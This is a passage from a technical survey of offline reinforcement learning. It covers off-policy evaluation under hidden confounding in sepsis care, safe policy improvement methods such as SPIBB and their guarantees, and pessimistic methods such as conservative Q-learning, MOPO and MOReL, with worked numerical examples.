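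They then gave 228 American critical-care physicians written descriptions of complex cases. Without advice, the physicians chose a treatment that a panel of five experts considered optimal 47.1% of the time. With a single recommendation from the model, that rose to 56.3%, although always following the recommendation would have given only 31.8%. The improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant. Still, the gap between 56.3% and 31.8% shows a limit of off-policy evaluation for advisory systems. The method estimates the value of always following the advice, but physicians often adjust it.

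### Unknown action probabilities

Doctors do not choose treatments by drawing from a known distribution, so analysts usually estimate the probability of each recorded action from how often doctors took it in similar states. If rewards are non-negative, underestimating this probability makes the policy being evaluated look better than it is, and overestimating it makes the policy look worse.

These errors multiply over a course of treatment. If each estimated probability is 10% too low, the weight after 13 decisions is almost four times too large. Dividing by the total weight cancels only errors that are the same for every patient. A doubly robust estimator can reduce the resulting error if its outcome model is accurate. Analysts can also check whether the estimated probabilities match observed frequencies in held-out patients.

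### Hidden causes

Even perfectly calibrated probabilities can mislead if there is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose doctors can see at the bedside whether a patient is frail, but frailty isn't recorded.

| Patients | Share | Doctors give the drug to | Survival with drug | Survival without drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 50% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
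| Frail | 50% | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The drug helps nobody. If everyone received it, 60% would survive, compared with 68% under the doctors' policy. But in the records, half of all patients received the drug, and 78% of those survived because most of them were robust. Each treated patient has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, so the estimated survival rate for treating everyone is 78%.

Clipping gives no reliable protection here. The proof that a clipped estimate is too low on average requires the unclipped estimate to be no higher than the true value on average, and hidden confounding violates that condition. A maximum weight of 10, or even 2, changes nothing because no weight exceeds 2. The maximum would have to be below about 1.74 to bring the estimate under the doctors' 68%, and nothing in the records shows that so low a maximum is needed. A 95% lower bound also fails, because it approaches 78% as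 the data grow and makes the harmful policy look like a certain improvement.

The error can go in either direction. Doctors give sicker sepsis patients more treatment, so an analyst who ignores severity will underestimate the benefit of treatment. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) warns that such an evaluation could wrongly favour never treating anyone.

Hidden information also makes the doctors' estimated policy a poor description of what they do. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) notes that the estimated policy treats their choices within a state as random. In the example, a program that gave the drug to a random half of patients would match the doctors' recorded frequency, but only 65% of all patients would survive.

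A simulator can reveal the error because it shows what the new policy would do. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag, who hid simulated sepsis patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learning program. Both weighted importance sampling and a model-based estimate overestimated how well the learned policy would perform, and it did poorly when they ran it in the simulator.

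The best remedy is to record the missing factor or, where ethical, to randomize some decisions. Otherwise, an analyst can ask how strong the hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion.

### Bounds for limited hidden confounding

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, put a limit $\Gamma$ on how much the hidden factor $u$ can change the odds of treatment. For a choice between two treatments, with $b(s)$ for the probability of treatment given the record and $b(s,u)$ for the probability given the hidden factor as well, they assume

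$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{b(s,u)\,/\,(1-b(s,u))}{b(s)\,/\,(1-b(s))} \;\le\; \Gamma.$$

A $\Gamma$ of 1 means no hidden confounding. For any larger value, each patient's correct weight lies somewhere in a known range. The worst case gives the smallest permitted weights to patients who did well and the largest to those who did badly. In the example, the lowest survival rate for treating everyone depends on $\Gamma$ as follows.

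| $\Gamma$ | Range of possible weights | Lowest survival estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 78% |
| 1.5 | 1.67 to 2.5 | 70% |
| 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.25 to 5 | 47% |

The apparent improvement over the doctors' 68% holds only if $\Gamma$ is below about 1.67. The true $\Gamma$ in this example is 4, because the doctors' odds of treating a robust patient are 4 to 1 but appear even in the records.

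Kallus and Zhou used such ranges to choose a policy as well as evaluate one. Their method looks for the policy with the best worst-case gain over a baseline. It can always return the baseline, whose gain is zero, so with enough data and a large enough $\Gamma$ the result should be no worse than current practice. But $\Gamma$ cannot be estimated from the records, so someone who knows the field has to judge which values are plausible. The ranges also widen quickly over many decisions. If the recorded odds are even and $\Gamma$ is 1.5 at each of 13 steps, the largest possible weight for a record is about 195 times the smallest.

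### Actions nobody took

Missing actions can bias an estimate in either direction, depending on the estimator. Suppose that 80% of patients are mildly ill, and 95% of them survive with or without treatment. The other 20% are severely ill and always receive treatment. Of these, 60% survive, but only 20% would survive without treatment. The overall survival rate under the doctors' decisions is 88%, and never treating anyone would lower it to 80%.

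Weighted importance sampling estimates 95% survival under the never-treat policy, because the only untreated patients are mildly ill. Ordinary importance sampling estimates 76%, because it counts the missing severe cases as deaths. This lower estimate depends on scoring death as 0 and survival as 1. With the AI Clinician's scores of −100 for death and +100 for survival, a missing case counts as 0, the same as a 50% chance of survival, which is too high for these patients.

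*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) did not use off-policy evaluation for sepsis, partly because a policy that withheld treatment from critical patients could score very highly. Scarce data can cause a similar problem in training. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treated these patients aggressively and many died, so training favored options that rarely appeared in the data. The researchers recommend considering only actions with enough data and only policies close to what doctors already do.

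A fixed rule creates an extreme version of this problem. Some American courts use risk scores to advise judges on whether to release people before trial. The analyst knows the scoring rule exactly, and it cannot depend on anything hidden. But the same record always produces the same score, so there is no overlap with a rule that would score that record differently, and no data on what would happen under that rule.

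Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and Jiang (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, limit how far the missing outcomes can differ from observed ones. In an invented example, a court flags anyone with a score of 4 or more as dangerous, and 91% of unflagged people with a score of 3 commit no new offence. If this rate can fall by at most 3 percentage points per extra point of score, then without a flag, at least 88% of people with a score of 4 and at least 85% of those with a score of 5 would commit no new offence.

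Suppose 92% of flagged people at each of these scores commit no offence, and the court subtracts 6 points for the harm of a flag, such as unnecessary detention. Flagging is then worth 86 points. Removing the flag at a score of 4 is worth at least 88, so it is an improvement even in the worst case. At a score of 5, removing the flag might be worth only 85, so the rule keeps it.

The full method finds the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the existing rule and widens the bounds to allow for sampling error. This limits the probability of choosing a worse rule if the assumption about the missing outcomes holds. The method keeps the existing rule if no change is clearly safe. Ben-Michael and colleagues also extended it to cases where a judge makes the final decision. They applied it to a field experiment on pre-trial risk scores, and it produced new rules that were as simple as the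 existing ones and could improve outcomes at a lower cost.

### A changing population

Old records can make a policy look too good or too bad if patients or treatments have changed since. The Boston data used for the AI Clinician cover 2001 to 2012, and the test data end in 2016.

When only the mix of patients has changed, and the records describe the relevant differences, analysts can reweight the old cases to match the new mix. This matters because a model's average advantage over doctors can depend on the mix. The figures from Sivaraman and colleagues imply that the model scored about 3.4 points above the doctors for patients whose plausible treatments varied less, but 1.43 points below them for those whose treatments varied most. If these estimates held elsewhere, the average advantage would disappear in a hospital where about 70% of patients belonged to the second group.

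Reweighting doesn't help if the effect of a treatment has changed, for instance because doctors now combine it with a new drug. The analyst then needs recent data, and the clinic has to keep measuring outcomes after it adopts the policy. When the future mix of patients is uncertain, a cautious analyst can choose a policy that beats the baseline under every plausible mix, though this only covers changes that someone thought to include.

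### Harm relative to a reference action

A policy that improves the average may still leave some people worse off than another treatment would have. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalize this kind of harm directly. If $Y(a)$ is the outcome a person would have under action $a$, and $a'$ is a reference action, the harm rate in state $s$ is

$$\text{HR}(s;a,a') = \Pr\big(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid s\big).$$

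In one example, four patients each face two choices between surgery and medication. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the decisions leave a patient worse off than medication would have. Choosing surgery only the first time lowers the total to 29 but halves the harm rate to 25%.

Nobody can observe the same person's outcome under both treatments, even in a randomized trial, so Li and colleagues assume a correlation $\rho$ between the two outcomes. Suppose both outcomes follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the new treatment is better by 1 on average. The harm rate is 24% if $\rho$ is 0, but only about 1% if $\rho$ is 0.9. Data on each treatment separately are equally consistent with both correlations, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

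Their method subtracts a multiple of the estimated harm rate from each recorded outcome and trains a policy on the adjusted data. They tested it on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with four possible treatments, one of them the reference. With a penalty of 5 and a correlation of 0, the estimated harm rate fell from 26.8% to 8.1%, while the average outcome fell from 6.06 to 5.11. The treatments in the data had an estimated harm rate of 38.3% and an average outcome of 3.35.

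These figures again come from weighted importance sampling with estimated action probabilities, and the method assumes no hidden confounding. The reported harm rate of the unpenalized policy stays at 26.8% for every assumed correlation, although the paper's formula depends on the correlation. The comparison therefore probably measures harm at a single correlation and is a weaker check on the correlation assumption than it appears. The definition of harm considers only each decision's immediate outcome, so a treatment that makes a patient worse this month and much better next month still counts as harmful.

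## Departing from the baseline only where data are plentiful (from 2019)

The sepsis researchers advised staying close to current practice, and a family of algorithms that began in 2019 turns that advice into a rule. The algorithm may change how often the policy takes an action only where the records contain many examples of that action, and it copies the old policy everywhere else.

### Comparing two policies in the same model

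Safe policy improvement starts from a data set and a baseline policy $\pi_b$, and requires a new policy $\pi$ with

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The margin $\zeta$ is the loss the user will tolerate, and $\delta$ is the chance of a larger loss. The 2015 algorithm met this requirement by testing a finished candidate policy with importance weights. The newer algorithms restrict the policy search using a model estimated from the data. They avoid importance weights, which grow very large over long runs, but their proofs require finitely many states and actions.

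Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, prepared the ground. They take the set $\Xi$ of all models that fit the data within error bars and look for

$$\arg\max_\pi\, \min_{M \in \Xi}\, \big(J_M(\pi) - J_M(\pi_b)\big).$$

The minimum picks the model in which the new policy compares worst with the old one. If both policies act alike in a poorly understood part of the problem, they gain or lose equally there, so the uncertainty doesn't count against the new policy. Maximizing the new policy's worst-case value without comparing it to the old policy's lacks this property. In a later gridworld test, a program trained that way stayed in the middle of the board, where it had the most data, instead of going to the goal.

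Petrik and his co-authors proved that their problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general, and offered an approximation. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) objected that the approximation assumes no error in the transition probabilities under the baseline and relies on a safety test that consistently failed in their experiments.

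### Copying the baseline below a threshold

Laroche and his co-authors gave up the exact optimum to get a fast algorithm. Its name, SPIBB, is short for the paper's title, "Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping", where "bootstrapping" means falling back on the baseline, not resampling data.

The algorithm uses the data to count how often each state-action pair occurs and to estimate transition probabilities and mean rewards. For every pair with fewer than $N$ visits, the new policy must take the action with the same probability as the baseline. In each state, the remaining probability goes to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value. The algorithm then recalculates the values under the new policy and reassigns the remaining probability, repeating both steps until the policy stops changing.

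Suppose a clinic can choose among three doses for patients in some state, and the threshold is 10 visits.

| Dose | Visits | Estimated value | Baseline | Unconstrained learning | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 0.9 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Medium | 36 | 0.6 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| High | 16 | 0.7 | 30% | 0% | 90% |

Unconstrained learning would give every patient the low dose because of four records. SPIBB leaves the low dose at 10% and moves the other 90% to the high dose, the better of the two doses with enough data to compare.

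A relaxed version lets the probability of a rarely tried action fall below the baseline's but not rise above it. It gives the same answer as SPIBB in the table. If the four low-dose patients had done badly and the estimate were 0.3, SPIBB would still give the low dose to 10% of patients, while the relaxed version would give everyone the high dose. The safety proof doesn't cover the relaxed version, because it acts on an estimate from four records.

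### What the guarantee contains

For the strict version, Laroche and colleagues proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the new policy is at most $\zeta$ worse than the baseline, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|\,2^{|\mathcal{S}|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_b)\big).$$

$V_{\max}$ bounds the size of any policy's value. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of future steps that matter, and it appears because an error in the transition probabilities adds to the loss at every step. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the first term by 10, so keeping that term constant takes 100 times as many visits. The number of pairs, $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$, appears because the error bars must hold for all pairs at once. The factor $2^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ counts the possible sets of next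 states, and the logarithm makes its contribution proportional to the number of states. The final bracket is the improvement that the estimated model predicts, which offsets part of the possible loss.

The proof groups a well-sampled action and the steps that copy the baseline after it into one long action, which lasts until the next free choice. If the baseline produced the records, they show where these long actions lead, so the model does not need an accurate estimate for each rare action separately.

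Laroche and colleagues tested the algorithms on a 5 × 5 gridworld, using 100,000 data sets of each size. Unconstrained learning improved on the baseline on average but fairly often returned a disastrous policy, sometimes even from large data sets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared in the data only once or twice. The worst 1% of SPIBB's policies performed close to the baseline, and the worst 1% from the relaxed version performed better than it. A rival method that subtracts $\kappa/\sqrt{n}$ from the reward of an action with $n$ visits had an excellent average when $\kappa$ was 0.003, but it behaved like unconstrained learning at 0.002 and avoided the goal at 0.004.

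The relaxed version did better than the strict one in most tests. Laroche and colleagues link this to the baseline's tendency to choose better-than-average actions. When a random policy collected the data instead, the strict version did slightly better. On randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, unconstrained learning beat both cautious versions on small data sets. It was also safe, because almost any change was an improvement.

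### A budget in place of a threshold, and a proof that failed

A fixed threshold treats 9 visits and 11 visits as completely different. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a budget for each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big| \le \epsilon.$$

The error $e(s,a)$ is proportional to one over the square root of the number of visits, so changing the probability of a rarely tried action uses more of the budget. Up to a constant factor, the errors for the three doses are 0.5, 0.17 and 0.25. A budget of 0.2 lets the algorithm move 30% of patients from the medium dose to the low one, since 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.17) is 0.2. The low dose then goes to 40% of patients, compared with 10% under SPIBB and 100% without a constraint.

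Nadjahi and colleagues described this soft version as provably safe. Their proof assumes that uncertainty doesn't grow too fast from one step to the next. For some constant $\kappa < 1/\gamma$, every state and action must satisfy

$$\sum_{s',a'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi_b(a' \mid s')\,e(s',a') \le \kappa\, e(s,a).$$

The left side is the average error at the next step. The proof adds up errors over all future steps, each at most $\kappa\gamma$ times the one before, and the total is finite only if $\kappa\gamma$ is below 1.

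Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, found a simple problem that breaks the assumption. Its starting state has a single action, which leads to one of $n$ final states with equal probability. Suppose there are four final states and 100 records, 25 for each. The error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$ at the start and to $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$ at the next step, so it doubles. With a discount factor of 0.95, the assumption allows it to grow by no more than about 5%. The error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ when the final states are visited equally often, and by more when they are not. For any discount factor, a large enough $n$ therefore violates the assumption, and above about 0.71 two final states are enough.

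This case is not unusual, since data become sparse wherever one action can lead to many states. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used as a benchmark. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and data set for which the assumption held at every state-action pair.

Their repair adds a second constraint, that in every state the new policy's actions must have an average estimated value at least as high as the baseline's. The estimate for each action is the plain average of the returns that followed it in the records. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's value is then no more than $\epsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ below the baseline's, where $G_{\max}$ limits the size of any return. Nadjahi and colleagues had proved a similar theorem, but their main algorithms didn't meet its condition, and Scholl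 and colleagues had to correct the value estimate it used. The new proof requires the returns for each state-action pair to be independent. Returns measured from nearby points in one long run overlap, so they aren't independent.

### When the baseline is unknown

SPIBB needs a baseline policy to copy, and hospital records don't contain one. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate it from the frequency of each action in each state. If an algorithm has a guarantee with the true baseline, their theorem adds to the possible loss

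$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| + 4\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $n$ is the number of runs, and it adds $2\delta'$ to the chance of error. One step of the proof treats the estimated baseline as if it had generated the data. This is informal, because the estimate was fitted to those same data.

No choice of threshold reduces the added loss. With 25 states, 5 actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and $\delta' = 0.025$, the added loss is 17.7 after 1,000 runs, although no policy's value can exceed 20. Reducing it to 1 takes about 312,000 runs. For the soft version, the gap that Scholl and colleagues found also affects the theorem.

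The estimated baseline worked much better in simulation than the formula suggests. Simão and colleagues used a helicopter navigation task with continuous states, where exact counts are impossible. They counted each recorded step as a partial visit to any nearby state and estimated the baseline with a neural network. The table shows the share of 1,000 data sets from which each method produced a policy better than the true baseline.

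| Method | 3,000 recorded steps | 10,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 58.2% | 97.3% |
| Soft version, true baseline | 99.0% | 100% |
| Soft version, estimated baseline | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Penalty on rarely tried actions | 0.6% | 87.6% |
| Double DQN, no safeguard | 0.1% | 7.6% |

With 3,000 steps, estimating the baseline cut SPIBB's success rate by more than a third. SPIBB still did far better than Double DQN, a standard deep-learning method, which nearly always did worse than the baseline.

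### Good averages and bad worst cases

Scholl and colleagues compared these algorithms in 10,000 trials on each of two benchmarks. The first consisted of random problems with 50 states, 4 actions and a nearly optimal baseline. The second, Wet Chicken, simulates a boat on a river that ends in a waterfall. The reward rises as the boat gets closer to the edge, but going over sends it back to the start. The boat has 25 possible positions and 5 actions, such as drifting or paddling back. The baseline policy steers toward the middle of the river and acts at random 10% of the time. The baseline's value is 29.8, compared with 20.7 for a fully random policy and 43.1 for the best one.

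Methods that penalize the estimated value of uncertain actions had the highest average performance on both benchmarks, and deep learning methods also adopted this idea. In the worst 1% of trials, methods that restrict the policy generally did better, especially when data were scarce. On the random problems, one penalty method, DUIPI, overtook them once there was enough data. Unconstrained learning did so badly in its worst river trials that its curve was outside the range of the published plot.

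Among the restricting methods, a soft version that limits only increases in an action's probability did best on both measures, though it has no safety proof. The original soft version, whose proof had failed, came second, and the repaired version was slightly behind it. SPIBB and its relaxed version came last.

Scholl and colleagues tuned every method for performance. The best thresholds for SPIBB were 10 visits on the random problems and 7 on the river. The soft versions, including the repaired one, ran with $\delta = 1$, so a guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$ gives no assurance there.

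### Two million visits per action

To find out what a meaningful guarantee would cost, Scholl and colleagues asked for a loss of at most 8 on the river, with 95% confidence. Even this is a weak demand, because a loss of 8 would leave the baseline barely better than random play. Ignoring any predicted improvement and solving the formula for the threshold gives

$$N = \frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|\,2^{|\mathcal{S}|}}{\delta}.$$

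They report a threshold of 1,832,114 visits for each state-action pair, using $V_{\max} = 20$ and $\gamma = 0.95$. The formula gives that figure when $\delta = 0.95$, which is 5% confidence. With the intended $\delta = 0.05$, it gives about 2.07 million, nearly 300,000 times the threshold that performed best. They left SPIBB out of the rest of this experiment because it would have returned the baseline.

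The theorem applies at a threshold of 7, but it then allows a loss of about 4,350 on a river problem where every return lies between 0 and 80. So although SPIBB is "provably safe", the proof gives a user no protection at the settings that work. The case for SPIBB at those settings rests on experiments. They are strong evidence for small simulated problems, but the theorem does not show that their results will hold on a new problem.

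Scholl and colleagues ran the other two methods with settings that gave useful bounds and with a slightly more random baseline, which had a value of 29.5. DUIPI estimates the variance of each action's value and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the value estimate. It ignores correlations and assumes a normal distribution, so it is only "semi-safe" in the 2015 sense. The table shows the average value over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs.

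| Recorded steps | Repaired soft version, Hoeffding | Repaired soft version, empirical Bernstein | DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 |

The soft version's guaranteed minimum was 21.5 throughout, while DUIPI's rose from 25.2 to 37.6. All the bounds held in every run, although they needed to hold in only 99%, which suggests they are looser than necessary. The gain from the empirical Bernstein inequality shows that the choice of formula matters a lot. Even so, 100,000 steps on a problem with 25 states yielded an improvement of less than 1.5.

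### Tighter bounds and larger problems

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes the factor $2^{|\mathcal{S}|}$. It splits each action that has many possible next states into a chain of two-way choices. The first choice is whether the next state is the first on a list or a later one, the second is whether it is the second or a later one, and so on. Each choice has only two outcomes, so the error bars no longer have to cover every set of next states. The chain exists only in the proof, and the algorithm doesn't change. The number of required visits now grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. A second version of the bound replaces the general inequality with a more exact calculation for two-way choices.

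For the river, with the same loss of 8 and 95% confidence, the improvement is modest.

| Basis for the threshold | Visits per state-action pair |
|---|---|
| Original SPIBB bound | 2,070,000 |
| Two-way choices | 1,180,000 |
| Two-way choices, more exact calculation | 870,000 |
| Best performance in tests | 7 |

The improvement is greater for larger problems. With 1,000 states and everything else unchanged, the original bound requires about 56 million visits, while the first new bound requires about 1.8 million.

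Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, use knowledge of which transition probabilities are equal. On a slippery grid, a single chance of slipping may govern every move. If 100 state-action pairs share it and each has 50 visits, their method credits each pair with 5,000 visits. Before looking at any data, the method also calculates the best and worst results possible if a helper or an opponent chose each next state, and discards actions that must be suboptimal given these limits. In their tests, the techniques together reduced the data needed by several orders of magnitude. The savings depend on the designer being right about which probabilities are equal, since pooling unequal ones would bias the model however much data there was.

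Other extensions listed by Galesloot and colleagues add limits on expected cost or handle larger problems by using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores only promising sequences of actions. Their own 2026 work combines SPIBB with a shield because, where data are scarce, SPIBB copies the baseline's dangerous actions along with its good ones.

They still call the number of visits needed for a tight guarantee prohibitive, and they ran SPIBB with thresholds of 3 and 7, using 3 for their version of Pacman, which has about 118,000 states. At that threshold and 90% confidence, the first of the two-way bounds allows a loss of about 360 times $V_{\max}$, although no policy can be worse than another by more than twice $V_{\max}$.

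## Assuming the worst about actions the data do not cover (from 2020)

Methods published from 2020 onwards are less rigid than copying the old policy wherever data are scarce. They let the policy take any action, but lower the estimated value of actions with little data. This approach is known as pessimism. It addresses the error that misled the hospital choosing among twenty rare doses, where the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high.

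### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0.5, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 0.65, so an algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimate overestimates its value by about 0.15 on average. Rarely tried actions are the most likely to have the highest estimate by chance, because their estimates vary most.

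In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call the link between the choice of action and the estimation errors a spurious correlation, because both come from the same data. If someone chose an action without looking at the data, its error would average zero.

Repeated updates make the problem worse. Q-learning moves its estimate for an action towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

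and the maximum tends to select an overrated action in the next state. The update then passes that excess back to the state before. Suppose every state has ten equally good actions and every step adds new errors of the size above. The highest estimate is about 0.15 too high at the last step and 0.31 too high one step earlier. With a discount factor of 0.99, the excess approaches 15 at the start of a very long run.

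A program that learns by acting would try the overrated action and correct its estimate, but a program that learns offline can't try it, so the error remains. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) measured these errors on three data sets from a simulated hopping robot. They trained 20 networks and used the lowest of their predictions as a safeguard, but the predicted values were still too high by about 2,500, 24,000 and 885,000.

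### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues proposed conservative Q-learning, or CQL, which adds a penalty to the usual training loss. With $y$ for the value that an ordinary update would aim at, it minimizes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) - \sum_a b(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)\right] + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big],$$

where both averages are over the recorded data. The first sum pushes down the values of actions the target policy would take, and the second pushes up the values of actions in the records. The squared term keeps the estimates close to what the data suggest. With a separate estimate for each action, the minimum for a single decision is

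$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)} - 1\right),$$

so the penalty on an action is $\alpha$ times its importance weight minus 1.

In the two-action example, B has a weight of 90 and A has a weight of about 0.10. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, the estimate for B falls from 0.8 to 0.711 and the estimate for A rises from 0.5 to 0.501. The target policy's estimated value is then 0.69, below the true 0.77. The slight overestimate for A is consistent with the theory, because CQL's lower bound applies to the policy's average value in each state, not to individual actions.

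For a single decision, the gap between 0.77 and 0.69 is $\alpha$ times the amount by which the mean squared weight exceeds 1. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies that amount as the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the two policies. CQL therefore penalizes the same spread in the weights that makes importance sampling unreliable.

When sampling error is included, the lower bound holds with high probability only if $\alpha$ is large enough, and the required value depends on constants that a user rarely knows. That value falls as data accumulate, but it grows without limit as the target policy approaches the behaviour policy, because the penalty vanishes there while the sampling error remains. If $\alpha$ is too large, the estimate is useless. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the estimate in the example is −0.03, although no reward is negative. The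 penalty depends on proportions, not counts, so B's estimate falls by the same amount whether its 1% of the data is one record or 10,000, unless someone reduces $\alpha$.

The practical version replaces the first sum with $\log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$, a smooth form of the maximum, which mainly lowers the values of the actions with the highest current estimates. On the three hopper data sets, its estimates were below the true values by 43, 11 and 7. It helped most with mixed data, scoring 91.1 on a combination of random and expert walking runs, where no earlier method scored above 2.7. On data from a single policy, it did about as well as earlier methods. Kumar and colleagues proved the lower bound for tables, linear functions and some idealized networks, but left a proof for the deep networks they used to future work.

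### Penalties for model uncertainty

Another approach trains the policy in a model of the environment learned from the records. The danger is that training finds places where the model wrongly predicts high rewards. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty for the model's possible error:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Here $u(s,a)$ is an upper bound on the total difference between the model's next-state probabilities and the true ones. The proof starts from the fact that the gap between a policy's value in the model and its real value equals the discounted sum of the model's errors in predicting the value of the next state. If no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size, no value is larger than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Setting $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ therefore makes the penalty $\lambda u(s,a)$ large enough to offset every such error, so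 the policy's value in the penalized model is a lower bound on its real value.

That $\lambda$ makes the penalty very large. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, $\lambda$ is 99, so an error bound of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from the reward, nearly the most a step can earn. Users tune $\lambda$ instead, so the proof no longer applies.

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) divide state-action pairs into known ones, where the model's error is at most $\alpha$, and unknown ones. In the model, any unknown pair sends the run to a HALT state that gives a large negative reward forever. In practice, the method trains several models and labels a pair unknown if their predictions differ by more than a threshold, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes.

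MOReL's lower bound is only approximate. Apart from errors in the estimated distribution of starting states, the pessimistic model can overestimate a policy's value by up to $2\gamma R_{\max}\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit is 198, while policy values can only range from −100 to 100.

Yu and colleagues point out that their softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. This can raise the return, but a large enough predicted reward can also outweigh the penalty for entering unfamiliar states. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant of MOReL that ends the run in unknown regions with a reward of zero. This is pessimistic only if continuing would be worth more than zero. If rewards count injuries as negative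 numbers, ending the run is the best possible outcome, so the policy will learn to enter unknown regions.

### Lower confidence bounds

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analysed the most direct form of pessimism. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, their algorithm picks the action with the highest value of

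$$\hat r(a) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{2N(a)}},$$

where $\hat r(a)$ is the average recorded reward and $N(a)$ is the number of records. The table applies this formula, with $\delta = 0.05$, to the clinic with three doses from the previous section. The last two columns shrink the penalty.

| Dose | Visits | Estimate | Full penalty | 60% of penalty | 40% of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
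| Low | 4 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.44 | **0.59** |
| Medium | 36 | 0.60 | **0.34** | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| High | 16 | 0.70 | 0.31 | **0.47** | 0.55 |

Each strength selects a different dose. Only the full penalty has a guarantee, and it favours the dose that clinicians already use most.

The guarantee has a short proof. The chosen action has the highest lower bound, so if every action's true value lies within its error bars, the chosen action is worth at least the best action's lower bound. That bound is at most twice the best action's penalty below its true value. The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best action, however poorly the data cover the others.

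Jin and colleagues extended this argument to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ from every estimate at step $h$. If the penalties cover the estimation errors in all states and actions at once with probability at least $1-\xi$, then with that probability

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

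Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $\hat\pi$ is the learned one. The expectation is over the optimal policy's path, so the loss is at most twice the expected total penalty along that path, and gaps in the data elsewhere don't increase this bound. For problems with finitely many states, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a penalty proportional to $H/\sqrt{n}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, for an action with $n$ records.

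Earlier theory usually required the data to cover every policy. Rashidinejad and colleagues instead measure coverage by the smallest number $C^*$ for which

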